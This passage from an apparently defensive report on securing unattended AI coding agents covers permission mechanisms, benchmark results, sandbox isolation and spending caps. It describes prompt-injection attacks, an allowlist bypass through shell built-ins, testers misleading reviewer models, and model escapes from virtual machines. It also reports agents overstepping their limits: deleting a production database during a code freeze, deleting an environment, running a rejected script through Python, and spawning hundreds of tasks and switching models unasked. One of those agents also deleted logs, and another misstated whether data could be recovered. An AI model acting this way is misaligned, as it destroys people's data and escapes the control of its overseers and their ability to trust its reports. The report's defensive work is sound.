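Three language models and two researchers independently checked source code and official documents to rate whether each harness had each mechanism. Of the 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and they couldn't settle the other 112. In 109 of the 205 confirmed cases, the mechanism stays off until the user enables it.

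That count slightly overstates the problem because it includes 26 auto-approve modes, for which off is the safe default. Excluding those modes, 83 of 175 protections, or 47%, are off by default. Read-only mode is off by default in 30 of the 31 harnesses that have it, while tool permissions are on in 22 of 29 and audit logs in 20 of 22. So a company can't assume that a protection is active just because a product offers it.

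Closed-source products are harder to judge. The raters couldn't settle 69 of their 130 combinations, compared with 43 of 270 for open-source products. For all 13 closed-source products, they couldn't tell whether the product filters injected instructions. Customers may have to ask the vendor or test the protection directly.

### What each mechanism changed in 2,500 trials

Zhu and colleagues built HarnessSecurity-Bench, published in October 2026, to measure the effect of these mechanisms. Its 23 coding tasks cover nine of the ten mechanisms, leaving out audit logs, which record actions without stopping them. The researchers tested six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They ran each task ten times per harness and setting, for a total of 2,500 trials. Each trial ran in a fresh container with GLM-5.2 as the agent's model.

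The user's request is always honest, and the attack comes from the material around it. In one task, the user asks for a job scheduler that retries failed jobs, and the project's maintenance notes falsely list emptying the job queue as a required step. Afterwards, one set of automatic checks tests for the work the user requested, and another tests for the attacker's effects, such as a deleted file or a planted secret that reached an outside server. Task completion is the share of checks in the first set that pass, and attack success is the share in the second.

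| Mechanism | Attack success when off | Attack success when on | Change in task completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-approve | 29.2% | 95.6% | up 18.3 points |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | down 24.5 points |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | down 1.5 points |
| Path limits | 95.0% | 46.9% | up 0.3 points |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | up 5.2 points |
| Project trust | 75.3% | 40.3% | down 20.0 points |
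| Tool permissions | 82.2% | 54.2% | up 0.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | down 34.0 points |
| Injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | down 1.9 points |

When auto-approve was off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests in place of a person, so the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how many attacks a developer would have let through. It is still useful for planning an overnight run, where the realistic choice is between a model reviewer and no reviewer.

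The value of that reviewer varied greatly between harnesses, although the agent's model and the reviewer were the same. In Gemini CLI, attack success was 3.3% with the reviewer and 100% without it, and task completion hardly differed. In Qwen Code, the reviewer stopped every attack, but task completion was only 50.0%, compared with 94.6% with auto-approve. In Codex CLI, 81.7% of the attack checks succeeded despite the reviewer. Codex asks for approval only when an action would leave its sandbox, which may explain why so many succeeded.

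Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, and almost all of the work it prevented needed the network. In one task, isolation stopped a malicious install script from sending data out, but it also stopped the agent from downloading the packages the user had asked for. Local code checks passed as often as they did without isolation.

Read-only mode lost even more, mostly because the tasks required saving changes. It suits an agent that only sorts issues or reviews code. The benchmark is a poor measure of how much security the mode adds, because few of these attacks succeeded without it.

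The average for path limits is misleading because results varied widely by harness. Path limits cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but attack success stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. Settings with the same name can stop completely different things in different products, so a company should test the setting in the harness it uses.

Project trust reduced task completion only in Gemini CLI, which would not start in folders marked as untrusted and so completed nothing in 40 trials. In the other four harnesses with this setting, attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4% and every completion check still passed.

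The denylist improved task completion because some attacks also spoiled the agent's work. When the agent followed a false instruction to copy a signing key, the key ended up in the report and made it invalid. However, the denylist's low attack rate may not hold against an attacker who finds a command that nobody thought to forbid. The attacks in those tasks deleted a table or copied a key, which someone writing a denylist could foresee.

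The injection filter stopped almost none of the attacks. It searches tool output for known suspicious patterns and adds a warning when it finds one, but these attacks looked like ordinary project instructions.

The benchmark has several limits:

- Each mechanism had its own two to four tasks, so the table can't rank the mechanisms against each other. The job scheduler task alone supplies five of every six attack checks behind the auto-approve figures.
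- All agents ran on GLM-5.2. The Claude models that ignored every real attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay might have lowered the attack rates and changed the differences between settings.
- The researchers ran local versions of the harnesses in Docker, a common container system, with simulated outside services. They didn't test the vendors' cloud products.
- They changed one mechanism at a time, so the results don't show how well a combination would work. An unattended run would normally use several.

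Attack success rose in all six harnesses under auto-approve, so the direction of the effect is still convincing. The exact percentages are much less likely to hold in another setup.

### Why command lists leak

The command allowlist halved attack success, but half of the attack checks still succeeded with it on. In one trial, Qwen Code's allowlist correctly rejected a script that the attacker had presented as a required check. The agent finished the real work and then ran the script anyway through Python, which the list allowed. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the script. Many programs can start other programs, so allowing one may also let the agent run programs that are not on the list.

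*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an attacker could bypass Cursor's allowlist even when the list was empty and every command should have needed approval. The flaw affects Cursor versions before 2.3, according to *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of known vulnerabilities.

The cause was that Cursor's checker let some shell built-ins run without asking the developer. Built-ins are commands that are part of the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Some can change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. Hostile text could therefore lead the agent to change one of these settings without the developer's approval. When the developer later approved an ordinary command, or the allowlist permitted it, the changed setting made that command run the attacker's code. Some variants of the attack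 needed only a built-in.

The security firm Pillar Security reported the flaw in August 2025, and in January 2026 Cursor released a fix that asks for approval whenever its checker can't classify a command. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) recorded no known exploitation as of 14 January. The fix needs someone to answer the approval prompt, so in an unattended run the harness should refuse unclassified commands.

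Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, says the problem arises because a command's name doesn't reveal what it will do. The result also depends on settings, files and earlier commands. The checker could include built-in commands, but a list of names would still miss other ways of changing what a permitted command does.

Lisichkin concludes that developers should give up allowlists, let the agent run any command, and isolate the whole environment. Cursor calls its own allowlist "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible. Still, an allowlist is worth keeping as an extra layer, because in the benchmark it stopped about half of the attack effects with little downside, and it forces an attacker to find a way around it. But since the list may fail, the company should choose its isolation assuming that an attacker can run any command.

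### A second model as reviewer

Unlike a list, a second model can take into account what the user asked for, although it will sometimes make the wrong decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how this works in Codex.

The main agent works inside its sandbox. When it needs to leave the sandbox, for example to edit a file elsewhere or contact a blocked host, the harness sends the request to a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. It has read-only access to look up missing facts, but rarely uses it.

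The reviewer's policy covers data theft, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. The reviewer can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions. It can allow a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids it. It denies critical-risk actions.

The reviewer never sees the main agent's hidden reasoning, so a request that looks innocent can pass even if its purpose is harmful. It also never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox. If the billing agent disabled the invoice test to make it pass, the reviewer would not check that change, because the agent is allowed to edit the project without asking.

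Auto-review fails closed, so an action doesn't run if the harness can't build the reviewer's prompt, the review session breaks down, the reviewer's answer is unreadable, or the review times out. After a timeout, Codex tells the main agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After a denial, the main agent receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

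A company can accidentally disable the reviewer by setting Codex never to ask for approval, because the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person.

Trębacz and colleagues report that most actions at OpenAI stay inside the sandbox and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the rest. In their artificial test cases, it denied roughly 90% or more of dangerous requests, depending on the type. But their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, which is unsurprising because the tool output it reads can contain hostile text. They advise against treating the reviewer as a guarantee or as protection from a model that hides its intentions.

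Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans since August 2026. It covers more actions than Auto-review does, because a classifier checks every tool call that the user's own rules haven't settled. Auto mode also ignores rules broad enough to let any code run. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, write attacks against auto mode. The classifier missed 12% of these at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

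After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. In an overnight run, that could leave the job waiting until morning. The company should find out whether its harness then stops, waits or continues.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The drop isn't due to the reviewer alone, because full access also removes the sandbox. Attacks on recent Claude models never succeeded in auto mode, but they succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so the results show little about what auto mode's classifier adds. The test dates from July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

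Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends an isolated environment, because the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or when the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. The classifier can screen actions that might be legitimate, and the environment should make unacceptable actions impossible, even if the classifier would allow them.

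### Accidents without an attacker

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change production systems. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

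The agent could still delete the data during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better recovery, and a mode in which the agent only plans. Of these changes, separating the databases matters most for an unattended run, because it protects the production data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

Approval checks can also miss an accident. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) describes an October 2025 bug report from a developer who said Claude Code deleted all his own files with permission checks on. Docker says the check did not detect that a shorthand in the command would expand to the developer's whole home folder. Docker has a commercial interest in such stories, but the same failure affects command lists, which check a command's text and can miss its effect.

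People disagree about the cause of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, in an account summarised by GeekWire, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that outages of this kind were "entirely foreseeable".

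Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It adds that the outage affected one service, which tracks customers' cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report of a second AI-related outage at AWS.

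Amazon's explanation is consistent with the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. An agent can make a bad choice with permissions that a person set too broadly, and narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion under either explanation. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a person must again approve access where mistakes do the most damage.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website, though the cases found so far had minimal impact.

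### What to allow, review and forbid

The company can let the agent act without review when the action couldn't do lasting harm outside the session, because somebody will read the branch before merging it. If an action could do such harm but is sometimes necessary, a second model can judge each request, and the request should be refused if that model fails or times out. If a single wrong approval would be unacceptable, the company should withhold the access the action needs, since an instruction or a reviewer may fail.

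For the overnight billing job, that gives roughly the following:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read, edit or delete files in the session's copy of the project | Allow | The original is safe, and people read the changes before merging |
| Run the build and the tests | Allow | They can run any code, so the sandbox has to contain them anyway |
| Push to the session's own branch | Allow, if the push can't start other jobs without approval | The main code doesn't change |
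| Install packages the project already uses, at fixed versions | Allow | The job needs them, and a new release can't slip in |
| Add a new package or contact a new host | Review | The fix may need it, but it can bring in hostile code or let data out |
| Post a comment or write to a connected tool | Review | Other people and automated systems may act on it |
| Change instruction files or CI files | Review, and have a person check them before merging | They can affect later runs on other machines |
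| Change Git settings or the harness's own settings | Forbid | They can run commands or weaken the limits on the agent |
| Search for credentials | Forbid | The task doesn't require it |
| Change or delete production data, or change access rights | Forbid | One wrong approval can cause permanent damage |
| Merge or deploy the fix | Forbid | Nobody has read it yet |

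## Choosing the container or virtual machine

An agent that is allowed to run the build and the tests can run any code, including code that an attacker has slipped into a library. The boundary around the session limits how far that code can get, and therefore how much damage it can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats potential damage as one of two parts of the risk from an agent, along with the likelihood of a failure.

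Programs open files, use the network and start other programs by sending requests, known as *system calls*, to a kernel. Containers, gVisor and virtual machines differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls, and so in what an attacker has to break to escape.

### Ordinary containers

Linux builds a container from several kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network connections. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use. A filter rejects some system calls. Every call that passes the filter goes directly to the host's kernel, which the other containers on the machine also use.

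An attacker therefore needs only one exploitable bug in the kernel code behind a permitted call. The filter can't block access to much of that code without breaking ordinary software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different system calls to run properly. Docker's default filter blocks only about 44, according to Anthropic's guide *Securely deploying AI agents*. A stricter filter is safer, but it is more likely to block a call that a compiler or test needs, and coding agents run both often.

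*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) examines seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let attackers escape from containers. One of them, Dirty Pipe, was a kernel bug that let an ordinary user change data that should have been read-only. Another, Leaky Vessels, was in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, and exposed the host's files. Whoever runs the containers has to keep both the kernel and runc up to date.

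Anthropic's guide also gives an example of a hardened container. It runs as an ordinary user instead of root, drops the special privileges Linux can grant a process, and prevents programs from gaining new ones. Its disk is read-only except for a few temporary folders. These settings make many kernel bugs harder to exploit, but the container still shares the host's kernel.

### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process with its own code for files, memory and networking. It intercepts each of the program's system calls and handles it without passing it directly to the host. The Sentry also makes its own system calls to the host when necessary, but a filter blocks any that aren't on a short list. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) counted 211 system calls that the Sentry offered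 to programs and only 55 that it used on the host.

An attacker has to take over the Sentry and then break out of its tightly restricted process, which usually takes several exploits in a row, according to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*. A Linux bug is also unlikely to exist in the same form in the Sentry, because the Sentry's developers wrote its code separately. However, some software won't run because the Sentry doesn't support every Linux system call. In 2019, it lacked 108 of the 319.

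### Firecracker and Kata Containers

A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Processor features called hardware virtualization separate it from the host. Code inside can use everything the kernel offers. The design treats everything inside the machine as hostile, so it allows for the possibility that this code takes over the kernel.

On the host, a virtual machine monitor imitates the microVM's hardware, such as its disk and network card, and KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, runs the guest on the processor. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel still needs a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor to break out to the host.

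Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon wrote for its cloud, exposes little for an attacker to exploit. Agache and colleagues report that it has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used general-purpose monitor. Firecracker also imitates only a handful of devices, while QEMU can imitate more than 40, including video and sound. A wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker to a nearly empty folder and 24 system calls, which limits what an attacker can do after taking it over. The jailer is optional, so it's worth checking for. The first version of Ghosh's Tracekit Box, for example, runs Firecracker without it.

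Kata Containers lets a company keep its usual container tools but runs the workload inside a lightweight virtual machine. On Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, this takes one configuration field, according to Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation*. The virtual machine monitor can be QEMU, Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor, so the strength of isolation can differ between Kata setups.

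Kata Containers needs either a physical machine or a cloud machine that allows virtual machines inside it. Many cloud machines don't allow this, and Moore and Zenla report that Amazon's physical machines cost more than $4 an hour. gVisor doesn't need either kind of machine.

### Whether a virtual machine is always stronger

Moore and Zenla argue that gVisor falls short of a virtual machine because it still depends on the host's kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* counters that the code imitating a virtual machine's hardware can be more complex than a simple system call, and often runs without a sandbox. Both sides have a product to defend, as Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a rival to gVisor. Their list of seven flaws deliberately left out those specific to virtual machines.

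gVisor's objection applies much more to QEMU than to Firecracker with its jailer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine in three different ways, even after the tester had updated the software. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the tester's conclusion that such a machine has "simply too much attack surface", including features as innocent as a display.

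Firecracker has no display, but it relies on KVM and the host's kernel, so the result is a warning for its users too. The result also matters to companies whose own agents have no special hacking ability, because an attacker could use a model like this to prepare an escape in advance and hide it in a package.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines. Its design puts the software that enforces the agent's rules in a second virtual machine, which the processor protects from both the agent and the host. If the agent takes over its own machine, the rules and logs remain intact. The prototype lost half or more of its network bandwidth and needs modified firmware, so it isn't ready for a company to adopt. But any company can apply the same principle by keeping the network filter, keys and logs outside the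 agent's machine.

### Start-up times and running costs

Published start-up times for Firecracker alone differ by a factor of almost 20, because people measure different things. Agache and colleagues timed the boot of a stripped-down kernel. Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, and averaged five starts on one machine that already had the image (the files from which a container starts). *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed only runc. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, included downloading the image and loading three large Python libraries.

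| What the time includes | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| runc creating a container | about 0.065 s | *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* |
| Firecracker booting a minimal system | under 0.125 s | Agache and colleagues |
| Restoring a saved sandbox with one library already loaded | 0.29–0.42 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Full container start with Docker | 0.57 s | Moore and Zenla |
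| Full container start with gVisor | 0.68 s | Moore and Zenla |
| Full container start with Kata | 1.91 s | Moore and Zenla |
| Full container start with Firecracker | 2.42 s | Moore and Zenla |
| Container start when the image isn't on the machine | 17.4 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |

A two-second difference in start time doesn't matter for an overnight job. Downloading and unpacking one part of the image took 15 of the 17.4 seconds, so a company that wants faster starts would gain far more from storing the image nearby than from choosing weaker isolation.

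Slowdowns during the run matter more, particularly with gVisor. It barely slows pure calculation, but Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. The file figure is out of date because it was measured when every such request went through a separate helper process, which gVisor (2023) acknowledged added significant overhead for little benefit with local files. gVisor now has an option that lets the Sentry open files itself, though this also gives an attacker who takes over the Sentry more to use.

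*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports much smaller slowdowns for gVisor, with sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower and 2 to 5 milliseconds added to each new network connection. These delays are small compared with the half-second to three seconds the agents waited for each model response. But those healthcare agents mostly called models, while a coding agent also installs packages and compiles code. When Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel, which is closer to that work, both gVisor and Kata took at least 50% longer than Docker. The company should time its own test suite before deciding.

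In 2020, Firecracker itself used about 3 MB of memory per virtual machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. Its disk access was slow, at around 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000, but Agache and colleagues expected to fix that.

### What the cloud services use

Anthropic uses virtual machines for its cloud sessions and OpenAI uses containers, but these labels aren't enough to tell which is more secure. A container may run inside a virtual machine, and "virtual machine" covers both QEMU with all its devices and Firecracker with its jailer.

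A company comparing them with GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Cursor or Devin should put the same questions to each vendor:

- Does any other customer's session use the same kernel?
- Which monitor runs the virtual machine, and how quickly does the vendor patch it?
- What survives from one session to the next, and for how long?
- Does the network filter run outside the machine that the agent controls?

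Companies that host their own agents can choose the container or virtual machine themselves. According to *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox use microVMs, while Nvidia's OpenShell can use either a container or a microVM. Terok uses containers that run without root privileges, with a microVM as an option.

### Mistakes that undo a good boundary

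An attacker doesn't need a kernel bug if the configuration already provides a way out. The common mistakes are easy to make because each one solves a practical problem:

- Mounting the Docker socket, the file through which programs control Docker, lets the agent give orders to Docker on the host. Docker normally runs there as root, so this amounts to control of the host. Teams do it when their tests need to start containers. Docker Sandboxes avoids the problem by putting a separate copy of Docker inside each microVM.
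- Privileged mode gives a container nearly all the host's privileges and access to its devices, and turns off the system-call filter. People often switch it on to get one stubborn tool working. Granting the single privilege that the tool needs is safer.
- Sharing host directories exposes whatever is in them. Anthropic's guide warns against sharing the folders that hold login keys and cloud credentials. Making a folder read-only stops changes, but the agent can still read and leak the contents.
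- Reusing a workspace passes files from one session to the next. If a session can write to the folders where Claude Code keeps its settings, Anthropic warns, it can leave behind commands that run outside the sandbox at the next launch.
- Letting several sessions write to one cache connects them, even if each has its own virtual machine. This is how code in Cline's issue-sorting job could have reached its release job. One trusted job should fill the cache, and the agents' sessions should only read it.

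Enclosing only part of the agent is another mistake. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands the agent runs, but the agent's file tools, connected tools and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs and recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

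Files written inside a sandbox can cause harm outside it even when the sandbox stays intact. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a series of seven escapes, most of which left the sandbox unbroken and planted a file that a trusted program outside it later ran.

### A fresh machine or a persistent one

A fresh machine starts from a known image, and the provider destroys it when the session ends. If a malicious package alters the compiler, that change disappears with the machine. A persistent machine saves time by keeping downloaded packages and unfinished work, but it would also keep the altered compiler and any keys that nobody deleted.

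A microVM can be reused between runs. Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, uses Firecracker but runs the same customer function in the same microVM many times, for up to 12 hours. Reuse is reasonable when every run has the same owner and code, but riskier for a coding agent that reads a different stranger's issue each time.

Companies are tempted to keep machines because they can't predict everything an agent will need. Sivaraman and colleagues studied 6,833 recorded agent sessions, and in 30.8% of them the agent's code called for new packages after its first step. They prepare several snapshots, which are saved copies of a running sandbox with common packages already in memory. Each request gets its own copy of the most suitable snapshot, which the system destroys afterwards. This cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods that used as much storage.

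Giving each session its own copy of a snapshot is safer than sharing a live sandbox, because one session's changes never reach another. But the snapshot must be clean, and so must any disk the provider saves after the setup script runs. The company should therefore use fixed package versions in that script and know how to discard a saved disk immediately.

Tracekit Box applies the same idea to the project's files. Ghosh gives each job a read-only copy of the project with an empty layer on top to hold the agent's changes. Anything the agent writes elsewhere is deleted with the machine. The top layer contains exactly what the job changed in the project, so the result is easier to review.

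### What isolation does not protect

The container or virtual machine protects the host and other customers from the session. It doesn't protect the code, keys and database connections that the company puts inside, because an attacker who controls the session can reach them without escaping.

For this reason, the Terok researchers exclude container escapes from their threat model and concentrate on keeping secrets out of the container. That is a sensible priority for a small team, since most of the harm described so far needed no escape. It would be a poor choice for a provider that runs many customers' sessions on one machine.

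An attacker doesn't have to break the sandbox if it can reach a vulnerable service on the host, and gVisor's documentation warns that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, partly through a service that the environments shared, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The company should therefore patch and restrict the package mirrors, caches and log collectors that sessions share as carefully as it does the sandbox.

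Sessions on the same processor can also leak information to each other through timing and other side effects of shared hardware. gVisor relies on the host to prevent this. On machines that run Firecracker, Amazon takes several measures, including turning off the processor feature that lets two programs run on one core at the same time. The risk is much lower for a company that runs only its own sessions on a machine.

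### Choosing for three kinds of code

For trusted private code, such as the billing project, a hardened container is enough if the machine under it runs only the company's own agent sessions. Lambda originally used a similar design, in which containers separated one customer's functions from each other and virtual machines separated the customers. The project's libraries still come from outsiders, so the company should start a new container each night and keep production systems and developers' files off that machine. Renting a virtual machine for each run provides the same isolation with less to configure.

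Tests of public contributions should run in gVisor or a microVM, because strangers can supply the code that the tests run. Each contribution should get a fresh machine that can't write to any cache a release job uses. gVisor is the practical choice on rented machines that don't allow virtual machines inside them, provided the project's tests run on it at an acceptable speed. Otherwise a microVM is simpler, because it runs an ordinary Linux kernel and breaks less software.

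If the company assumes the code is hostile, for example when an agent analyses malware, it should use a microVM with a minimal monitor and the jailer switched on, and destroy the microVM after one job. The Trail of Bits test makes it reasonable to plan for the code escaping the microVM, so the host should be fully patched, hold no credentials, have no route to the company's internal network, and run no one else's work.

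## Setting hard caps on compute, time and money

A session that can't escape its machine can still run all night, fill the disk or spend thousands of dollars on model calls. A *resource cap* limits how much processor time, memory, disk space, running time, tokens or money a session can use. The cap is hard if something outside the agent's reach enforces it, such as the host's kernel, the provider's scheduler or the model's billing account.

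A budget written in the prompt is not a hard cap, because the model often has no running total of what the session has spent, and hostile text can include instructions to keep going. A package that secretly mines cryptocurrency will run regardless of the prompt. A limit that the agent can raise is not a hard cap either. Claude Code, for example, has a default command timeout of two minutes, but the model can request up to ten, so worst-case estimates should assume ten minutes per command.

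### What happens at each limit

In a Linux container, control groups enforce limits on processor time, memory and the number of processes. Docker sets no processor or memory limit unless the person starting the container specifies one.

A control group might allow a session 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100-millisecond period, which equals two full processors. Once the session's processes have used their share, the kernel pauses them until the next period. A test that has to finish within a few seconds may then fail because it runs too slowly, although the throttling itself causes no errors.

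Reaching a memory limit is more disruptive, because a program can't continue without the memory it needs. When the group reaches its limit, the kernel first frees what it can, such as cached copies of files. If that isn't enough, it kills a process, usually the one using the most memory. This is called an *out-of-memory kill*, and the process can't save its work first. If the harness runs in the same group as the build, the kernel may kill the harness and end the session.

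A limit on the number of processes guards against a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine freezes. Once the limit is reached, the kernel blocks new processes. The existing copies remain, so the agent may be unable to run another command, but other sessions on the host continue normally.

Limiting how much a session stores requires a file system quota or a fixed-size virtual disk, because control groups can slow disk traffic but don't cap storage. When the space runs out, writes fail, which can leave half-written files.

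A virtual machine's size caps the compute an agent can use. An agent with root can change the control groups inside the machine, but it can't add memory or processors.

The harness usually enforces command timeouts, but a program can sometimes keep running past the timeout by detaching itself from the command that started it. A session deadline is harder to evade if the provider enforces it by shutting down the whole machine.

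An agent that reaches its limit on tokens or money always overshoots it a little, because nobody knows the cost of a response until it is complete. In July 2026 GitHub added a spending limit per session to Copilot's command-line tool and its SDK for building agents. The limit covers model calls, subagents and background work combined, and an unattended run ends when it reaches the limit. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) calls this a soft cap, because a response already under way finishes first. The excess is small with one agent, but if 50 agents share a budget, all 50 may have a response under way when the money runs out.

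### The limits vendors publish

The table is current as of December 2026, with three exceptions. Codex's entry reflects OpenAI's documentation as of April 2026. The disk size for Jules, Google's cloud agent, comes from an August 2025 announcement (Google, 2025), while its task limits come from Google's *Limits and Plans*. Cursor's memory figure comes from an undated reply in a support forum thread, *Cloud Agent unclear error and termination of sessions when using too much ram*.

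| Service | Machine | Time, number of runs or spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | About 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory, 30 GB of disk | 2 minutes per command by default and 10 at most, then up to 30 more in the background |
| Copilot cloud agent | A standard GitHub machine, unless the organization chooses another type | 59 minutes per session, or less if the company sets a shorter limit |
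| Codex cloud | No figures given | No figures given |
| Jules | 20 GB of disk | 15, 100 or 300 tasks in 24 hours, and 3, 15 or 60 at once, depending on the plan |
| Cursor cloud agents | 16 GB of memory, with no disk space to use as overflow | A spending limit that the customer sets |

Resource limits for one product don't apply to another from the same vendor. The limits in Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk, are for the sandboxes Anthropic rents to companies that build their own agents.

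When a command in a Claude Code session reaches its time limit, the harness moves it to the background instead of stopping it, and it can run there for up to 30 more minutes, according to Anthropic. A command with a two-minute timeout can therefore run for 32 minutes, and one with a ten-minute timeout for 40. The extra time lets a slow build finish, but a cryptocurrency miner could use it too. Commands that a project runs automatically at the start of a session have a ten-minute limit, but Claude Code doesn't enforce it if the project marks them as asynchronous. Anthropic's list of time limits has no deadline for the session as a whole, so a company that wants one should enforce it another way.

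Where a company sets a limit also affects whether a single project can get around it. The machine Copilot ran on used to depend on a file in each repository, which somebody could change by merging a branch. GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that since April 2026 an organization's administrators can set the machine type centrally and lock it. This stops a single project from switching to a larger machine.

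### How spending gets out of hand

An agent can run up a large bill without any attacker involved, just by retrying a step that never succeeds. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's agent was reconciling accounts when it hit a corrupted empty value that its formatting tool couldn't handle. The agent kept trying to correct the value, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. At that rate, a limit of 160 calls would have stopped it in under a minute, at a cost of roughly $530.

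Agents can also start other agents. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a test version of Codex, asked to check a user interface, started 826 child tasks and switched to a more capable model without asking. The user had set no spending limit. The $78,000 is an estimate in a second-hand account, and the agent had deleted most of the logs that might have confirmed it. Whatever the sum was, a limit on each task does little if the agent can create more tasks, so child tasks have to draw on their parent's budget.

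A dollar figure on an agent's account may not cap its spending. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing firm Maxio, discovered that his agent had wasted $1,000 of tokens over a weekend, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*. The agent's account did have a $1,000 figure attached to it, but Churchill's *The token wallet that refilled itself* (2026) points out that this was the amount the account charged to his card each time its balance ran out.

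Even a session that is making progress gets more expensive as it goes on, because the provider charges for the whole history each time the harness resends it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the arithmetic. If the starting prompt has P tokens, each tool result adds T tokens, and the session makes N calls, the total input is:

N × P + (N × (N − 1) / 2) × T

Suppose the prompt has 10,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000 tokens to every later call. A session of 32 calls then uses about 0.8 million input tokens, while a session of 320 calls uses about 54 million, 66 times as much. Harnesses can slow this growth by shortening the history, and providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Even so, a long loop costs far more than one would expect from its number of calls.

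### Attacks that aim at the bill

An outsider can exploit this growth. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker gains control of the answers from an outside service that the company has already connected to its agent. Each answer looks plausible, is heavily padded and is written to prompt another request. The attacker needs no keys and no access to the company's machines.

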